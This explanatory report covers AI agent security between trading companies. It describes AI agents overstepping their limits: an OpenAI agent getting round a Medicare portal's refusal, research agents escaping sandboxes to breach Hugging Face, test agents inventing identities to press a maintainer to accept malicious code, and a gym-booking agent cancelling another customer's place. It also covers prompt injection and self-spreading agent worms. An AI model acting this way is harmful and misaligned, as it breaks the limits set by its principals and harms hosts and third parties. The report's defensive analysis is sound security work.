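The Australian Signals Directorate, or ASD (2026), the country's cyber-security agency, calls this specification gaming: an agent uses a loophole to technically achieve the objective in a way that conflicts with what the user meant. It considers unsafe actions more likely when instructions are ambiguous, the system enforces its boundaries poorly or the agent can exploit security weaknesses. The buyer controls only the instructions and the choice of agent, while the supplier is responsible for the ordering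 system's boundaries.

In Okta's tests, several agents exceeded their instructions, for example by switching to tools that nobody had told them to use. The security company Irregular warns that an agent can take significant offensive actions, even against its owner, without direction from its designers or an attacker. An owner can at least read the agent's logs afterwards, but a supplier can't tell from a cancelled reservation whether the agent misjudged its task, was hijacked by a web page or followed the buyer's orders.

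### A stolen credential and a misbehaving holder

In all the causes so far, the purchasing agent itself uses the credential. A thief who copies the credential can do similar damage while the purchasing agent is idle or placing legitimate orders. If the supplier accepts bearer tokens, it would accept the thief's requests too and log them under the buyer's name.

The two problems call for different remedies:

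- Proof of possession stops a thief who has only the token. A hijacked or overzealous agent has the private key too and signs its harmful requests correctly.
- Revocation followed by a new credential solves the thief problem, provided the buyer has closed the hole through which the credential leaked. If the agent itself misbehaves, a new credential just lets the same agent back in.
- A theft says something about how well the buyer keeps its secrets, but it is no evidence about how the purchasing agent behaves. A supplier that records the thief's conduct against the agent will draw the wrong conclusion.

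The supplier may be able to tell a thief's requests from the agent's by indirect signs. A thief often connects from unfamiliar addresses, uses different software or asks for data that the agent never needed. None of these signs is conclusive, because the buyer may have moved its agent to a new cloud provider or given it a new task. The quickest check is probably to ask the buyer whether its own logs contain the same requests, since any that are missing were sent by someone else.

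Agent misbehavior and credential theft can also overlap, because a misbehaving agent may give its credentials away. In one of Okta's tests, researchers asked an agent to complete a form for a fictitious business. Without being asked, the agent entered all its stored credentials, including passwords and a token for the software platform GitHub, into a visible field. If a criminal had run the form, they would have had the credentials, and the next harmful request would have come from a person instead of the agent.

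### The public record: one theft and several break-ins

The Salesloft Drift case of August 2025 was a data theft in which no agent misbehaved. Drift is an AI chat agent that companies use to talk to potential customers, and many gave it a token to access their Salesforce customer databases. From 8 August or earlier until at least 18 August, an attacker used stolen Drift tokens to export large amounts of data from these databases. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's account of the campaign, say that the attacker then searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems. They found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform.

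Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues extended their warning from Salesforce to every service that customers had connected to Drift, because the attacker had also read email from a very small number of Google accounts.

Each organisation checked the tokens separately, and each check passed because the tokens were genuine. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked them on 20 August, twelve days after the first known use. Kolhe, who works for Okta, points out that the organisations had no shared mechanism for alerting each other, and that the internet company Cloudflare heard about the problem only on 23 August. A better check at any single company would have needed to detect that someone other than the rightful holder was using a genuine token.

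The breach that an unnamed organisation reported to the AEPD looks like a break-in by a person who used an agent as a tool. According to the notification, the agent logged in, searched the application for weaknesses, found one, changed personal data and viewed invoices. The AEPD says a third party allegedly used the agent, and Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack* quotes the agency's description of the agent "as an instrument" that linked the phases of an attack. Biometric Update's *Agents are going rogue* instead treats the case as an agent acting on its own. The AEPD has not said whose login the agent used, and it was still reviewing the organisation's account of the breach when it published the case on 14 September.

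In the Medicare incident of June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a government web portal although no hostile user was involved. OpenAI had the agent research public spending on medicine during an internal evaluation. On 18 June the agent visited a public portal where Services Australia publishes statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Its first requests were routine. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the portal then refused it some information, and the agent found a way around this. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer".

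The agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the agent also wrote files to an internal server. There was apparently no credential to check, since Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a secondary account that draws on the Guardian, says the agent used no private account or password.

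This case starts like the valve example. The portal admitted the agent for a legitimate purpose, and the agent later acted against the portal. But this agent took what the portal had explicitly refused it, whereas in the full pattern the agent misuses access that the host has granted.

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, was a larger break-in. The agents came from OpenAI, which had been training and testing research models that it did not plan to release. OpenAI says that many of the training environments had no internet access and no channel between agents, but that the agents found ways to get both. It says one internal research model drove the later attack.

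OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the agents used other people's credentials, which third parties had left publicly exposed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that they also entered the environment of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, and a user's account on another service. The agents had therefore both stolen access and overstepped their task. A monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not have to stop.

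In a statement that Scientific American quotes, Hugging Face reported "many thousands of individual actions" by an autonomous system but could not name the model behind them, and it did not learn the source until much later. Credentials tied to the agent's real principal would have made the source easier to identify, but when an agent uses someone else's credentials, they don't identify its principal.

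### The public record: misuse of open access

The *Incident Report* by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a cyber-security challenge that AISI ran 122 times with seven models to compare a new simulated network with an existing one. AISI deliberately allowed the agents to use the internet and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

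Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, spread over 9 of the 43 runs with that model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. These are not rates for agents in general, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent.

That agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project on GitHub. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also wrote a prompt injection, planting instructions where other AI systems might read them. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

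*AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) calls this an authority failure, because the agent could do more than its operators meant to authorize. It contrasts this with containment failures such as OpenAI's, in which agents defeat the controls around them. Both terms describe the failure from the home system's side. From GitHub's side, an outside user had opened accounts under false identities and broken the terms of service, as GitHub confirmed, and it made little difference that AISI's sandbox had held.

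Several of the causes above were present at once. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. But agents overstepped even in runs where they had the instructions they needed. The home system's rules were also looser than the host's. According to AISI's technical report, as quoted by the legal news service Out-Law, nobody had "explicitly told" the agents what they were prohibited from doing on the internet. AISI is unsure when the agent understood that its targets were real, and whether it partly believed that it was in a fictional test.

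Agents faced even less of a check at DseWiki, a German-language programming wiki that anyone can edit. Fortune (2026) reports that a research group called the Nightingale collective found that OpenAI's agents had used the wiki as a message board for about two months and made more than 15,000 edits. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, though such a name doesn't prove who runs an account. When moderators began to delete the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others. The wiki's software permitted the edits, but the deletions showed that the host did not want them.

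### The gym booking

The closest case to an admitted agent acting against its host is a trivial one involving gym bookings. In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported that a man called Andrew had asked an OpenClaw agent to book gym classes. The agent found a way to book further ahead than the gym allowed. When Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class, he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. *AI Genie in the Wild*, a post by the security writer Bruce Schneier, quotes the agent as replying that it had removed the person in first place as a test and that "it actually went through". Schneier (2026) had previously used this sort of example as a hypothetical in his talks.

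Andrew's request already conflicted with the interests of the gym and its other customers, because he could move up only if someone else moved down. But he had not asked the agent to remove anyone, and ASD classifies the removal as an action he did not explicitly approve. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reports that when he told the agent to undo the removal, it replied that it could not.

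Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that the gym's software had no safeguard to stop one user from cancelling another's reservation. The software permitted the cancellation in the sense that it carried out the request, but the gym surely never meant to give customers this power. The supplier's ordering system could have the same gap, which would let the purchasing agent cancel a competitor's valve order.

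The evidence is weaker than the publicity suggests, because Andrew works for a company that sells AI products and ASD's notice takes its facts from ABC's report. None of these accounts says outright that the agent was logged in as Andrew, but this is a reasonable guess because it was making bookings for him. If so, the gym's system admitted the agent as a customer without detecting that it was an agent.

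### Which cases fit the full pattern

The table sorts the cases by what the host could have checked. For the last question, it separates what the host's software allowed from what its rules allowed, because several hosts' software allowed things their rules forbade.

| Case | Was the credential genuine? | Did the agent that received it use it? | Did the receiving system permit the act? | What it was |
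|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | Yes | No, a thief did | Software yes, rules no | Theft |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | Apparently none used | Not applicable | No, it had refused | Break-in by an agent |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Some were, but they belonged to others | No | No | Break-in with other people's credentials |
| AISI's test runs, July 2026 | Working accounts under invented identities | Yes, though later agents reused some accounts | Software partly, rules no | Misuse and attempted attack |
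| DseWiki, 2026 | None needed | Not applicable | Software yes, moderators no | Misuse of an open site |
| Gym booking, August 2026 | Probably the customer's own login | Probably, on the customer's behalf | Software yes, rules no | Nearest to the full pattern |
| Breach notified in Spain, September 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | No | Alleged break-in by a person with an agent |

In the full pattern, an issuer gives an agent a genuine credential, another organisation knowingly accepts the agent, and the agent then misuses its access. None of these cases meets all three conditions. The gym booking comes close, but the credential probably belonged to a person and the gym did not know it was dealing with an agent. Bhushan also mentions that Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real systems from test environments, but this was again a break-in.

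The most likely reason for the gap is that few companies let strangers' agents in yet. Hosts are also bad at noticing when agents misbehave. Services Australia learned of the June breach only because OpenAI reviewed its agents' past activity in August and emailed it on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government is now investigating why its own systems missed it. In the AISI case, the institute discovered its agents' behaviour and notified GitHub. If an admitted agent stays within its permissions, the host has even less chance of noticing, because the agent's actions trigger no alerts. A supplier whose stock is tied up by reservations that lapse may conclude that its customers are unreliable.

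The lab cases do not show how often a commercial purchasing agent would behave this way. AISI had disabled safety filters, OpenAI's research models were not meant for release, and AISI says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. The gym agent, if the story is accurate, was handling a routine request for an ordinary consumer, and one missing check in the host's software was enough to let it act against the host.

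## How harm passes from an admitted agent to other agents

The agent that booked gym classes harmed one gym and one customer, and as far as anyone knows the harm went no further. The purchasing agent could cause harm that spreads further, because the supplier's agents read its messages and write files, send invoices and answer other customers. Suppose it falsely tells the quoting agent that every customer now gets 15% off valves, and asks it to record this and let others know.

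### The path of one false discount

The quoting agent reads the message because its job is to answer customers. If it accepts the claim, it writes the discount into the pricing notes it shares with the billing agent. It has permission to write there, so no access check stops it.

The billing agent opens the notes when it prepares the next invoice. It finds a rule in a file that its own company's agents maintain, and nothing in the file shows that the rule came from a customer. It follows the rule, taking 15% off and telling each customer about the new discount.

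Another customer's purchasing agent then reads the announcement on a genuine invoice from a supplier it already deals with. It may increase its next order, or repeat the figure to other suppliers as the going rate. Once someone notices, the supplier can correct its own notes but not what the second customer's agent has stored.

### Persuasion and technical connections

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary paper by two Federal Reserve researchers, treats persuasion between agents as a route of contagion in its own right. A compromised agent makes a request look authorised, and the recipient carries it out using its own legitimate access. Harm can spread this way even though every agent stays within its own permissions and nobody has broken into the recipient.

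The technical route needs no such agreement from the recipient, because it runs through things that agents share, such as credentials, tools or a machine they can all reach. The supplier's quoting and billing agents might log in to the accounting software with the same key. If the purchasing agent gets the quoting agent to reveal that key, whoever controls the purchasing agent can issue credit notes in the billing agent's name without sending the billing agent any message. An infected add-on in a shared folder would similarly compromise every agent that loads it.

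Some cases involve both routes. The pricing notes are a technical connection, but if the billing agent reads them and decides what to do, it also has to be convinced that the false rule is right. No convincing is needed if an ordinary program applies the notes automatically.

The supplier needs to know which route is involved because the usual remedies differ. Nagaraj and Lee observe that separate networks, careful handling of credentials and isolated tools target the technical route. A company can do all of this well and still have a billing agent that treats whatever is in the notes as true.

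An admitted agent may also have connections that it has no information about. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, a paper by researchers at Tencent, examined 14 public set-ups for testing agents. In one of them, a coding tool ran each agent in its own container, a closed-off environment on a shared machine. The researchers placed newly generated text in one container and could read it from another because both were on the same default network. Turning off the second container's network access stopped this. The test showed that a path existed, but not whether agents would find it by themselves, because the researchers had told the receiving side where to look.

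### How readily one agent obeys another

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 18 language models would install malicious software on the machine they were working on. Seventeen models (94.4%) did so when the instruction was in the user's prompt, and 15 (83.3%) did so when it was hidden in a document that the agent looked up. The researchers then had one agent read the poisoned document and pass the request to a second agent that could run commands. All 18 models complied with the other agent's request, including three that had refused in at least one of the earlier tests.

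These percentages count models, and a model counted as vulnerable if a single attempt succeeded. The researchers used six wordings and ran each up to three times, which allows 18 attempts. A model that gave way only one time in ten would still have counted as vulnerable with a probability of

$$1 - 0.9^{18} \approx 85\%.$$

So the 100% figure doesn't mean that agents always obey each other. The models also date from July 2025 or earlier, which is old for this field.

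A bigger problem in applying the result to foreign agents is that both agents belonged to one system, and the researchers had set up the second solely to carry out what the first asked. An agent with that role has little reason to refuse. The supplier can give its quoting agent a reason by stating in its instructions that the purchasing agent works for a customer and that customers don't set prices.

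The result is more relevant to the next step, from the quoting agent to the billing agent. If the purchasing agent gets the quoting agent to repeat its request, the billing agent receives that request from another of the supplier's own agents. A foreign agent may therefore only need to convince one of the supplier's agents, and an attacker would prefer the one whose job is to help outsiders.

The Tencent researchers tested newer models on a similar handover with RogueHandoff-20, a benchmark of 20 scenarios from areas such as software releases, refunds and medical communication. In separate runs, each agent received a legitimate task, a direct request for a prohibited action, and an unfinished job to take over. In the unfinished job, a model with weakened safeguards had already gathered the facts and prepared the prohibited action. The new agent received this history with the single instruction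 "Continue". A protected log recorded what the agent did. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the agent carried out the prohibited action.

| Model | Legitimate task | Direct harmful request | Unfinished harmful job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

A supplier that tested GLM-5.3 only on ordinary work would have seen no harm. Even a test with direct harmful requests would have made the agent look much safer than it is when it picks up a colleague's half-finished job.

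How complete the job was also mattered. When the researchers cut the history short, GLM-5.3 Flash caused harm in 6 of 60 runs, and in all six the history still contained a complete, ready-to-run command. If this pattern holds more widely, giving the billing agent a finished draft of a price change is more dangerous than giving it a long note arguing for one.

The figures are rough because each model ran each scenario only once per condition, so a single scenario changes a rate by five percentage points. The researchers calculate that zero harm in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 13.9%. They also presented the harmful history to the agent as its own earlier work. A customer's message would not normally look like that, so the benchmark again fits a handover inside the supplier better than first contact with a stranger.

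### Spread over several agents

An agent that obeys a harmful request spreads it only if it passes the text on, often in a later session when it no longer has the original conversation. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied texts that get agents to do this. They used a language model to write many variants, kept those that spread best, and had the model vary them again.

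In the first experiment, six agents worked on a shared coding project. One of them started with a planted idea and could only send messages. The researchers counted another agent as infected only if its memory file clearly argued for the idea at the end. Harmless ideas, such as a devotion to whales, spread among agents running on most of the models. The idea that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. When the first agent could message only one other agent, which then had to convince the rest, few agents adopted either kind of idea.

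The second experiment was closer to dealings between strangers. Two agents met, exchanged messages and then lost all memory of the conversation except what they had saved in files. The infected agent then met a new agent. The instructions in the planted texts ranged from creating a file with an advertisement to deleting a user's files.

Agents were more likely to spread the text if they had saved it in the file that the software loads into their standing instructions. These agents infected the next one in 55% of meetings, compared with 17% for agents that had saved the text in any other file. Most of the gap came from agents that never passed the text on, which happened in 23% of meetings for the first group and 68% for the second. The first agent, whose standing instructions already contained the text because the researchers had put it there, infected the next one in 61% of meetings.

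How the billing agent gets its pricing notes therefore matters to the supplier. If the software loads them at the start of every session, a false rule in them resembles the 55% case. If the agent has to open them itself, the rule may go unread for a while.

Susceptibility varied a lot between models, and greater capability did not reliably protect them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread the text even when its own instructions contained it, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents with a task spread the text less, mainly because the task distracted them. Infection also dropped considerably when the agents were told they were meeting through a social network, which made them more suspicious.

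Given that last finding, if a supplier checks a purchasing agent's credentials and then tells its own quoting agent that this is a "verified partner", the quoting agent might scrutinize the partner's messages less. Papadopoulos and colleagues did not test this, but it would be easy to test. Until someone does, the supplier should probably word the notice as "identity checked, content not checked".

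The experimental conditions favoured the planted texts. Agents could rewrite their own standing instructions and talk for ten or more turns, and the researchers had developed the texts mostly against Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The same method failed to produce a self-spreading post on a copy they built of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. On the real Moltbook, they found several attempts to spread such texts but no evidence that any had spread very successfully. They call the risk real but currently limited.

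The attack in *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) got much further on unmodified OpenClaw software. The agents ran as separate installations and communicated in shared chat channels, as agents with different owners do. The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials across five models, and in 82% of the trials where it spread as a recommended add-on. It used both routes. A message persuaded the agent to change its own configuration. The software then loaded the harmful text at every restart, and the agent passed it to others.

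The infection lasted for up to five handovers and weakened mostly because the models reworded the text as they passed it on. An adapted version reached comparable rates on Hermes, so the vulnerability is not limited to OpenClaw. OpenClaw's own sandbox, which restricts what an agent can do on its machine, stopped the attack completely. But none of the publicly visible configurations that Zhang and colleagues examined enabled the controls that would break the cycle.

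In each of these experiments, a single research team ran all the agents. None involved two companies with separate rules, a contract and a credential check between them. The work on OpenClaw is closest to the supplier's situation, though a company's ordering system should have stricter settings than a hobbyist's default installation.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face gives some idea of how widely harmful behaviour can spread among agents outside such experiments. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* cites an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood, which counted about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents on an unauthorised message board and about 700 that took part in the attack. It is unclear how much of this was contagion, since agents with similar tasks may have found the board or the strategy independently.

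### When an outbreak grows

Whether a harmful instruction dies out or keeps spreading depends on how many further agents each affected agent affects on average. This number is the branching ratio. Nagaraj and Lee add up the contributions of the two routes:

$$R = cq + c'p$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $c$ is the average number of other agents to which an agent has a technical connection, such as a shared credential or tool.
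- $q$ is the probability that the harm crosses one such connection.
- $c'$ is the average number of agents that an agent can send text to.
- $p$ is the probability that a recipient of such text does what it asks.

To take invented figures, suppose each agent has technical connections to 4 others and the harm crosses each with a probability of 10%. It can also write to 10 agents, each of which gives in with a probability of 8%. Then

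$$R = 4 \times 0.1 + 10 \times 0.08 = 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2.$$

Each affected agent affects 1.2 others on average, so the outbreak can grow. It may still fail by chance at the start. In a large population, the share of agents that a successful outbreak eventually reaches, $S$, solves

$$S = 1 - e^{-RS},$$

which gives about 31% for $R = 1.2$. In this model the probability that a single first case leads to such an outbreak is also about 31%. The rest of the time, the harm stops after a few agents.

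Now suppose the companies halve the number of agents that each agent can write to, from 10 to 5. The ratio falls to 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. One case then leads to 0.8 further cases on average, those lead to 0.64, and so on, which adds up to

$$1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.8} = 5$$

cases in all, including the first. If they halve the technical connections instead, the ratio falls only to 1.0, right at the threshold. With these figures, most of the danger is in the messages.

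A company that works only on the technical side can miss the outbreak altogether. If $p$ were 15%, the message route alone would contribute 1.5 to the reproduction number. An outbreak that took off could then reach at least 58% of the agents, however thoroughly the companies separated their networks and credentials.

### Where real agents break the assumptions

The formula assumes that an affected agent spreads harm by both routes, whichever way the harm reached it, but this may be wrong. An agent persuaded to do something harmful can pass on the argument that persuaded it, but it has no stolen key to pass on. If persuaded agents pass on only persuasion, the threshold depends on the larger of the two terms. In the example that is 0.8, so the outbreak would not grow even with all ten message contacts. Nagaraj and Lee still recommend the sum as the more cautious measure, because they think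 the harmful act in a shared workspace is often writing something that other agents read, as when the quoting agent edits the pricing notes.

The model also connects agents at random, so no agent has vastly more contacts than average, but in trade some agents do. Suppose 200 customers' agents each talk only to the supplier's quoting agent, which can write to all of them. The average number of contacts is about 2, and with $p$ at 8% the message term is 0.16, which looks safe. But if one customer's agent affects the quoting agent, the quoting agent can be expected to affect about 16 of the other 199. The supplier should therefore check its best-connected agent before the average.

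Another assumption is that recipients give in independently. Many agents run on the same few models, so a text that convinces one copy will often convince the next. If ten recipients each have an 8% chance of giving in and act independently, there is a 43% chance that none gives in. If they all react identically, there is a 92% chance that none does and an 8% chance that all ten do. The average number that give in is the same, but in the second case the supplier would see a long quiet period and then a sudden large failure.

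Using different models would help with this. It would also help on the technical route, because an exploit written for one piece of software often fails on another. It may help less against persuasion, because any model that does billing can understand a false discount rule.

In the experiments, the probability $p$ also varied with the model, the agent's task and where the text was stored. The way information is presented can change it too. Nagaraj and Lee cite a trading experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025), in which agents saw good news labelled red and bad news labelled green. About a quarter of their decisions became outright errors, although the agents had been given the probabilities they needed.

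Finally, the formula assumes that harm has only one chance to pass through each connection, and it leaves out recovery. The billing agent reads the pricing notes for every invoice. If each reading had a separate 8% chance of convincing it, the chance that it would be convinced at least once over ten invoices would be 57%. On the other hand, an agent may notice the error and stop relying on it.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, include both effects in a model of how a single false statement spreads among cooperating agents. In the early stage, the error grows if

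$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta.$$

Here $\beta$ is the probability that, in a given round, one agent's output leads another agent that reads it to rely on the error. $\rho(A)$ measures how densely the agents read one another. If every agent reads the same number of others, $\rho(A)$ equals that number. $\delta$ is the rate at which agents drop the error. Fitting the model to groups of agents with different layouts gave $\beta$ between 0.37 and 0.92 and $\delta$ of at most 0.025 per round. The agents almost never corrected themselves, and the error ended up in 82% to 100% of them.

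These errors occurred within a single system, where the agents were supposed to build on each other's work. The supplier's quoting and billing agents have a fairly similar relationship. Once the false discount is in the notes, it no longer needs to look like an instruction, because the billing agent treats it as a fact about prices.

Nobody has measured the four quantities in Nagaraj and Lee's formula for real companies that trade through agents. A supplier can count its own agents' contacts, but it can't see how many other agents its customers' agents write to. For now the formula is more useful for comparing two changes to a system than for predicting an outbreak.

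### Defences on the channel

Limits on tools and contacts reduce the number of connections. The supplier can also try to make messages less harmful, which mainly reduces $p$.

The easiest defence to add is a warning. Papadopoulos and colleagues added a short paragraph to an agent's standing instructions about "mind viruses", described as patterns of thought that try to spread themselves. Agents given this warning became almost completely immune, even when the researchers tried to write new texts to overcome it. In many cases the warned agent also convinced the infected one to clean up its own instructions.

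The warning can't be expected to protect equally well against every harmful message. The texts in that study contained requests for agents to copy them and pass them on, which is what the warning described. A message containing only the false claim "valves are 15% off" has no such request. The supplier could add a more specific warning, for instance that customers' agents may make false claims about prices, but nobody can write one for each possible lie.

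Fixed message formats are much stricter. The supplier could accept quote requests only as a form with a part number, a quantity, a delivery date and a currency, and have ordinary software reject anything else. The quoting agent would then never read a sentence that the purchasing agent wrote, so the false discount could not get in this way. This works only if every field tightly restricts what it accepts, because a 500-character box for "delivery instructions" would allow free text again.

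A form prevents the buyer from asking whether a valve tolerates seawater, and such questions are probably a main reason for having a language model answer customers. The supplier might use the form for orders and payments, where mistakes are expensive, and allow free text only to an agent that cannot change prices. A form also doesn't stop an agent from entering false values, since a fraudster's bank account number has the same format as a genuine one.

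Rephrasing keeps free text, but a separate program rewords each message before the quoting agent reads it, to try to destroy phrases that work only in their exact form. The experiments on spread offer some indirect evidence for this defence, because agents often reworded the planted texts by themselves. In the OpenClaw tests, rewording was the main reason that chains weakened. In some of the chains that Papadopoulos and colleagues ran, however, the text kept spreading at the same rate while its original message faded. The texts that kept their message best told each agent to copy them word for word, and a rephrasing program would interfere with that copying.

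None of this work tested rephrasing as a deliberate defence. Rephrasing seems poorly suited to the valve example, because an accurate paraphrase would repeat the false discount. The rephrasing program is also likely to be a language model, so it may itself follow the hostile text.

A more fundamental approach is to treat messages from other agents as data about what the sender wants or claims, with no authority of their own. The quoting agent has to respond to requests for quotes, but a customer's message could be allowed to affect only that customer's quote. Nagaraj and Lee call for a similar separation, in which a request from another agent never carries the permissions of the recipient's principal. The Tencent researchers want a fresh authorisation at every handover, so that the billing agent checks a price change against current policy even if another agent has already prepared it. They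 have not tested how well this works.

Telling the model to follow this rule is not enough, because a language model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's message as one stream of text. Software outside the model has to enforce the rule. For example, the software that stores the pricing notes could reject any new discount that lacks a sales manager's approval, even if the quoting agent has accepted it. The first handover might still succeed, and the quoting agent might promise one customer a discount that doesn't exist, but the false discount would not reach billing.

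To apply such rules, the software needs a record of where each claim came from, and that record has to stay attached through every summary and handover. In the valve example, the quoting agent drops the source when it writes the discount into the notes in its own words. With the record attached, the entry would read "15% off all valves, according to buyer's agent, unconfirmed", and the billing agent or a simple filter could hold back the discount.

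Xie and colleagues built an add-on that sits between cooperating agents, records which claims came from which, and steps in when an error starts to spread. It doesn't change who talks to whom. In their experiments it prevented the final infection in at least 89% of runs, but it worked on factual errors inside one system, so the figure may not hold for a hostile message from another company. Defences against malicious instructions can also make agents worse at working together, as sometimes happened in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, an earlier experiment that the Tencent researchers cite.

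Good records also help after a failure. If the supplier knows which notes and invoices were based on the purchasing agent's message, it can quarantine those and keep the rest of the business running. But these records normally stay inside the company. When the supplier announces a discount, the second customer's agent can't tell that the claim came from another buyer unless the supplier includes that information.

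## Minimal default permissions for agents from outside

Filtering messages doesn't change the purchasing agent's permissions. The supplier can also restrict those, so that an outside agent can do very little until somebody grants it more. If the purchasing agent has no way to reach the shared pricing notes, it can't plant a false discount there, whatever its principal or an attacker has told it to do.

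In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should have only the privileges their job requires. This limits the damage an error or attack can do to what those privileges allow. The paper also recommended that a system refuse access unless somebody has granted it, because people make mistakes when they write access rules. A user soon complains about a missing permission, but nobody may notice a missing ban until somebody exploits it.

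Under this rule, an agent with a valid credential from another company can initially take only a small, fixed set of actions in the supplier's ordering system, the same for every newcomer. The system refuses everything else until the supplier grants it, perhaps after the agent has built up a record. The scope in the credential cannot enlarge this set. If newcomers can't place orders, an agent with a mandate to spend €50,000 a month can't spend any of it at the supplier.

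### How to build it

A permission is safest when the supplier ties it to one task, one recipient and a short period. For example, the supplier could let a buyer's agent place one order before noon on Friday, for up to 200 valves at the price in a particular quote, delivered to the buyer's registered address. This is safer than a general permission to place orders. A hijacked agent could still place an order the buyer no longer wants, but it could not order 2,000 valves or send them somewhere else.

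Authority should also shrink whenever one agent hands work to another. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, gives this rule a precise form. A scope consists of three sets of permissions (for resources, types of action and classes of data) and a list of prohibited combinations of actions. When two scopes combine, each permission set $P$ and the list $X$ become

$$P = P_1 \cap P_2, \qquad X = X_1 \cup X_2,$$

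so the result permits only what both scopes permit and prohibits every combination that either one prohibits.

Suppose the buyer's mandate allows reading the catalogue, asking for quotes and placing orders, while the supplier's default role allows only reading and asking for quotes. The purchasing agent can do only what both allow, which is to read and ask for quotes. If it passes the work to a helper whose scope covers only reading, neither the helper nor any agent further down the chain can regain the right to ask for quotes. Software outside the model computes these permissions, so an agent can't gain more by persuasion. Budgets work similarly, since whatever earlier agents have used counts against each helper's budget. If the supplier can't verify the chain behind a helper, it can treat the helper as a newcomer.

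The supplier's software then has to check each action when the agent attempts it. An ordinary program can do this because an agent acts through tool calls. Each call consists of the name of an action and some values, such as a part number and a quantity, which the program can compare with a list of rules.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, built such a check and let the rules change during a task. In their example, a user asks an agent to do whatever an email from Alice requests. The first set of rules allows the agent only to find that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account, so the agent needs permission to read messages and to post. Once it has looked up the user's Slack name, the rules allow it to post to that name only. One of the messages contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. The agent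 tries to obey, but no rule allows it to send email, so the call fails and the agent then posts the summary.

A language model writes these rules and proposes the changes, and the planted text could mislead that model too. A separate program therefore uses formal logic to compare the new rules with the old ones. Changes that only remove permissions take effect at once, but any that add permissions need approval. In Shi and colleagues' tests on office, banking and travel tasks, only 6% of the changes added permissions.

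The supplier also needs to keep separate accounts and data for each outside agent. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that anything several users share, such as the supplier's pricing notes, is a potential path between them. If the purchasing agent's requests can affect only this buyer's folder, a false discount can spoil only this buyer's invoices. Many companies don't yet separate even their own agents this way. Otsuka and colleagues report that only 21.9% of organisations give agents independent identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. If agents shared a key, the supplier could not restrict one without restricting them all.

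Finally, a person should approve actions that nobody can undo. The software must block the action until the person approves it, because the model may not follow an instruction such as "always ask before deleting". For a change of delivery address, a clerk could phone the number the supplier already has on file, since the number in the request might belong to a thief.

### The confused deputy

Limits on the purchasing agent do not help much if it can get a more powerful agent to act for it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how this happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare had also given the compiler permission to write to a system directory so that it could collect usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A customer named the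 billing file as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

The code that wrote the output was correct at first and became unsafe only when somebody gave the compiler the extra permission. The compiler then had authority from both the customer and Tymshare, but no way to indicate which it was using. The engineers added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

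Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable ticket that identifies an object and permits its use. The customer hands the compiler a ticket for the output file, and the compiler uses its own ticket for the statistics file. A customer who has no ticket for the billing file can't hand one over, so knowing the file's name is no longer enough to make the compiler write to it.

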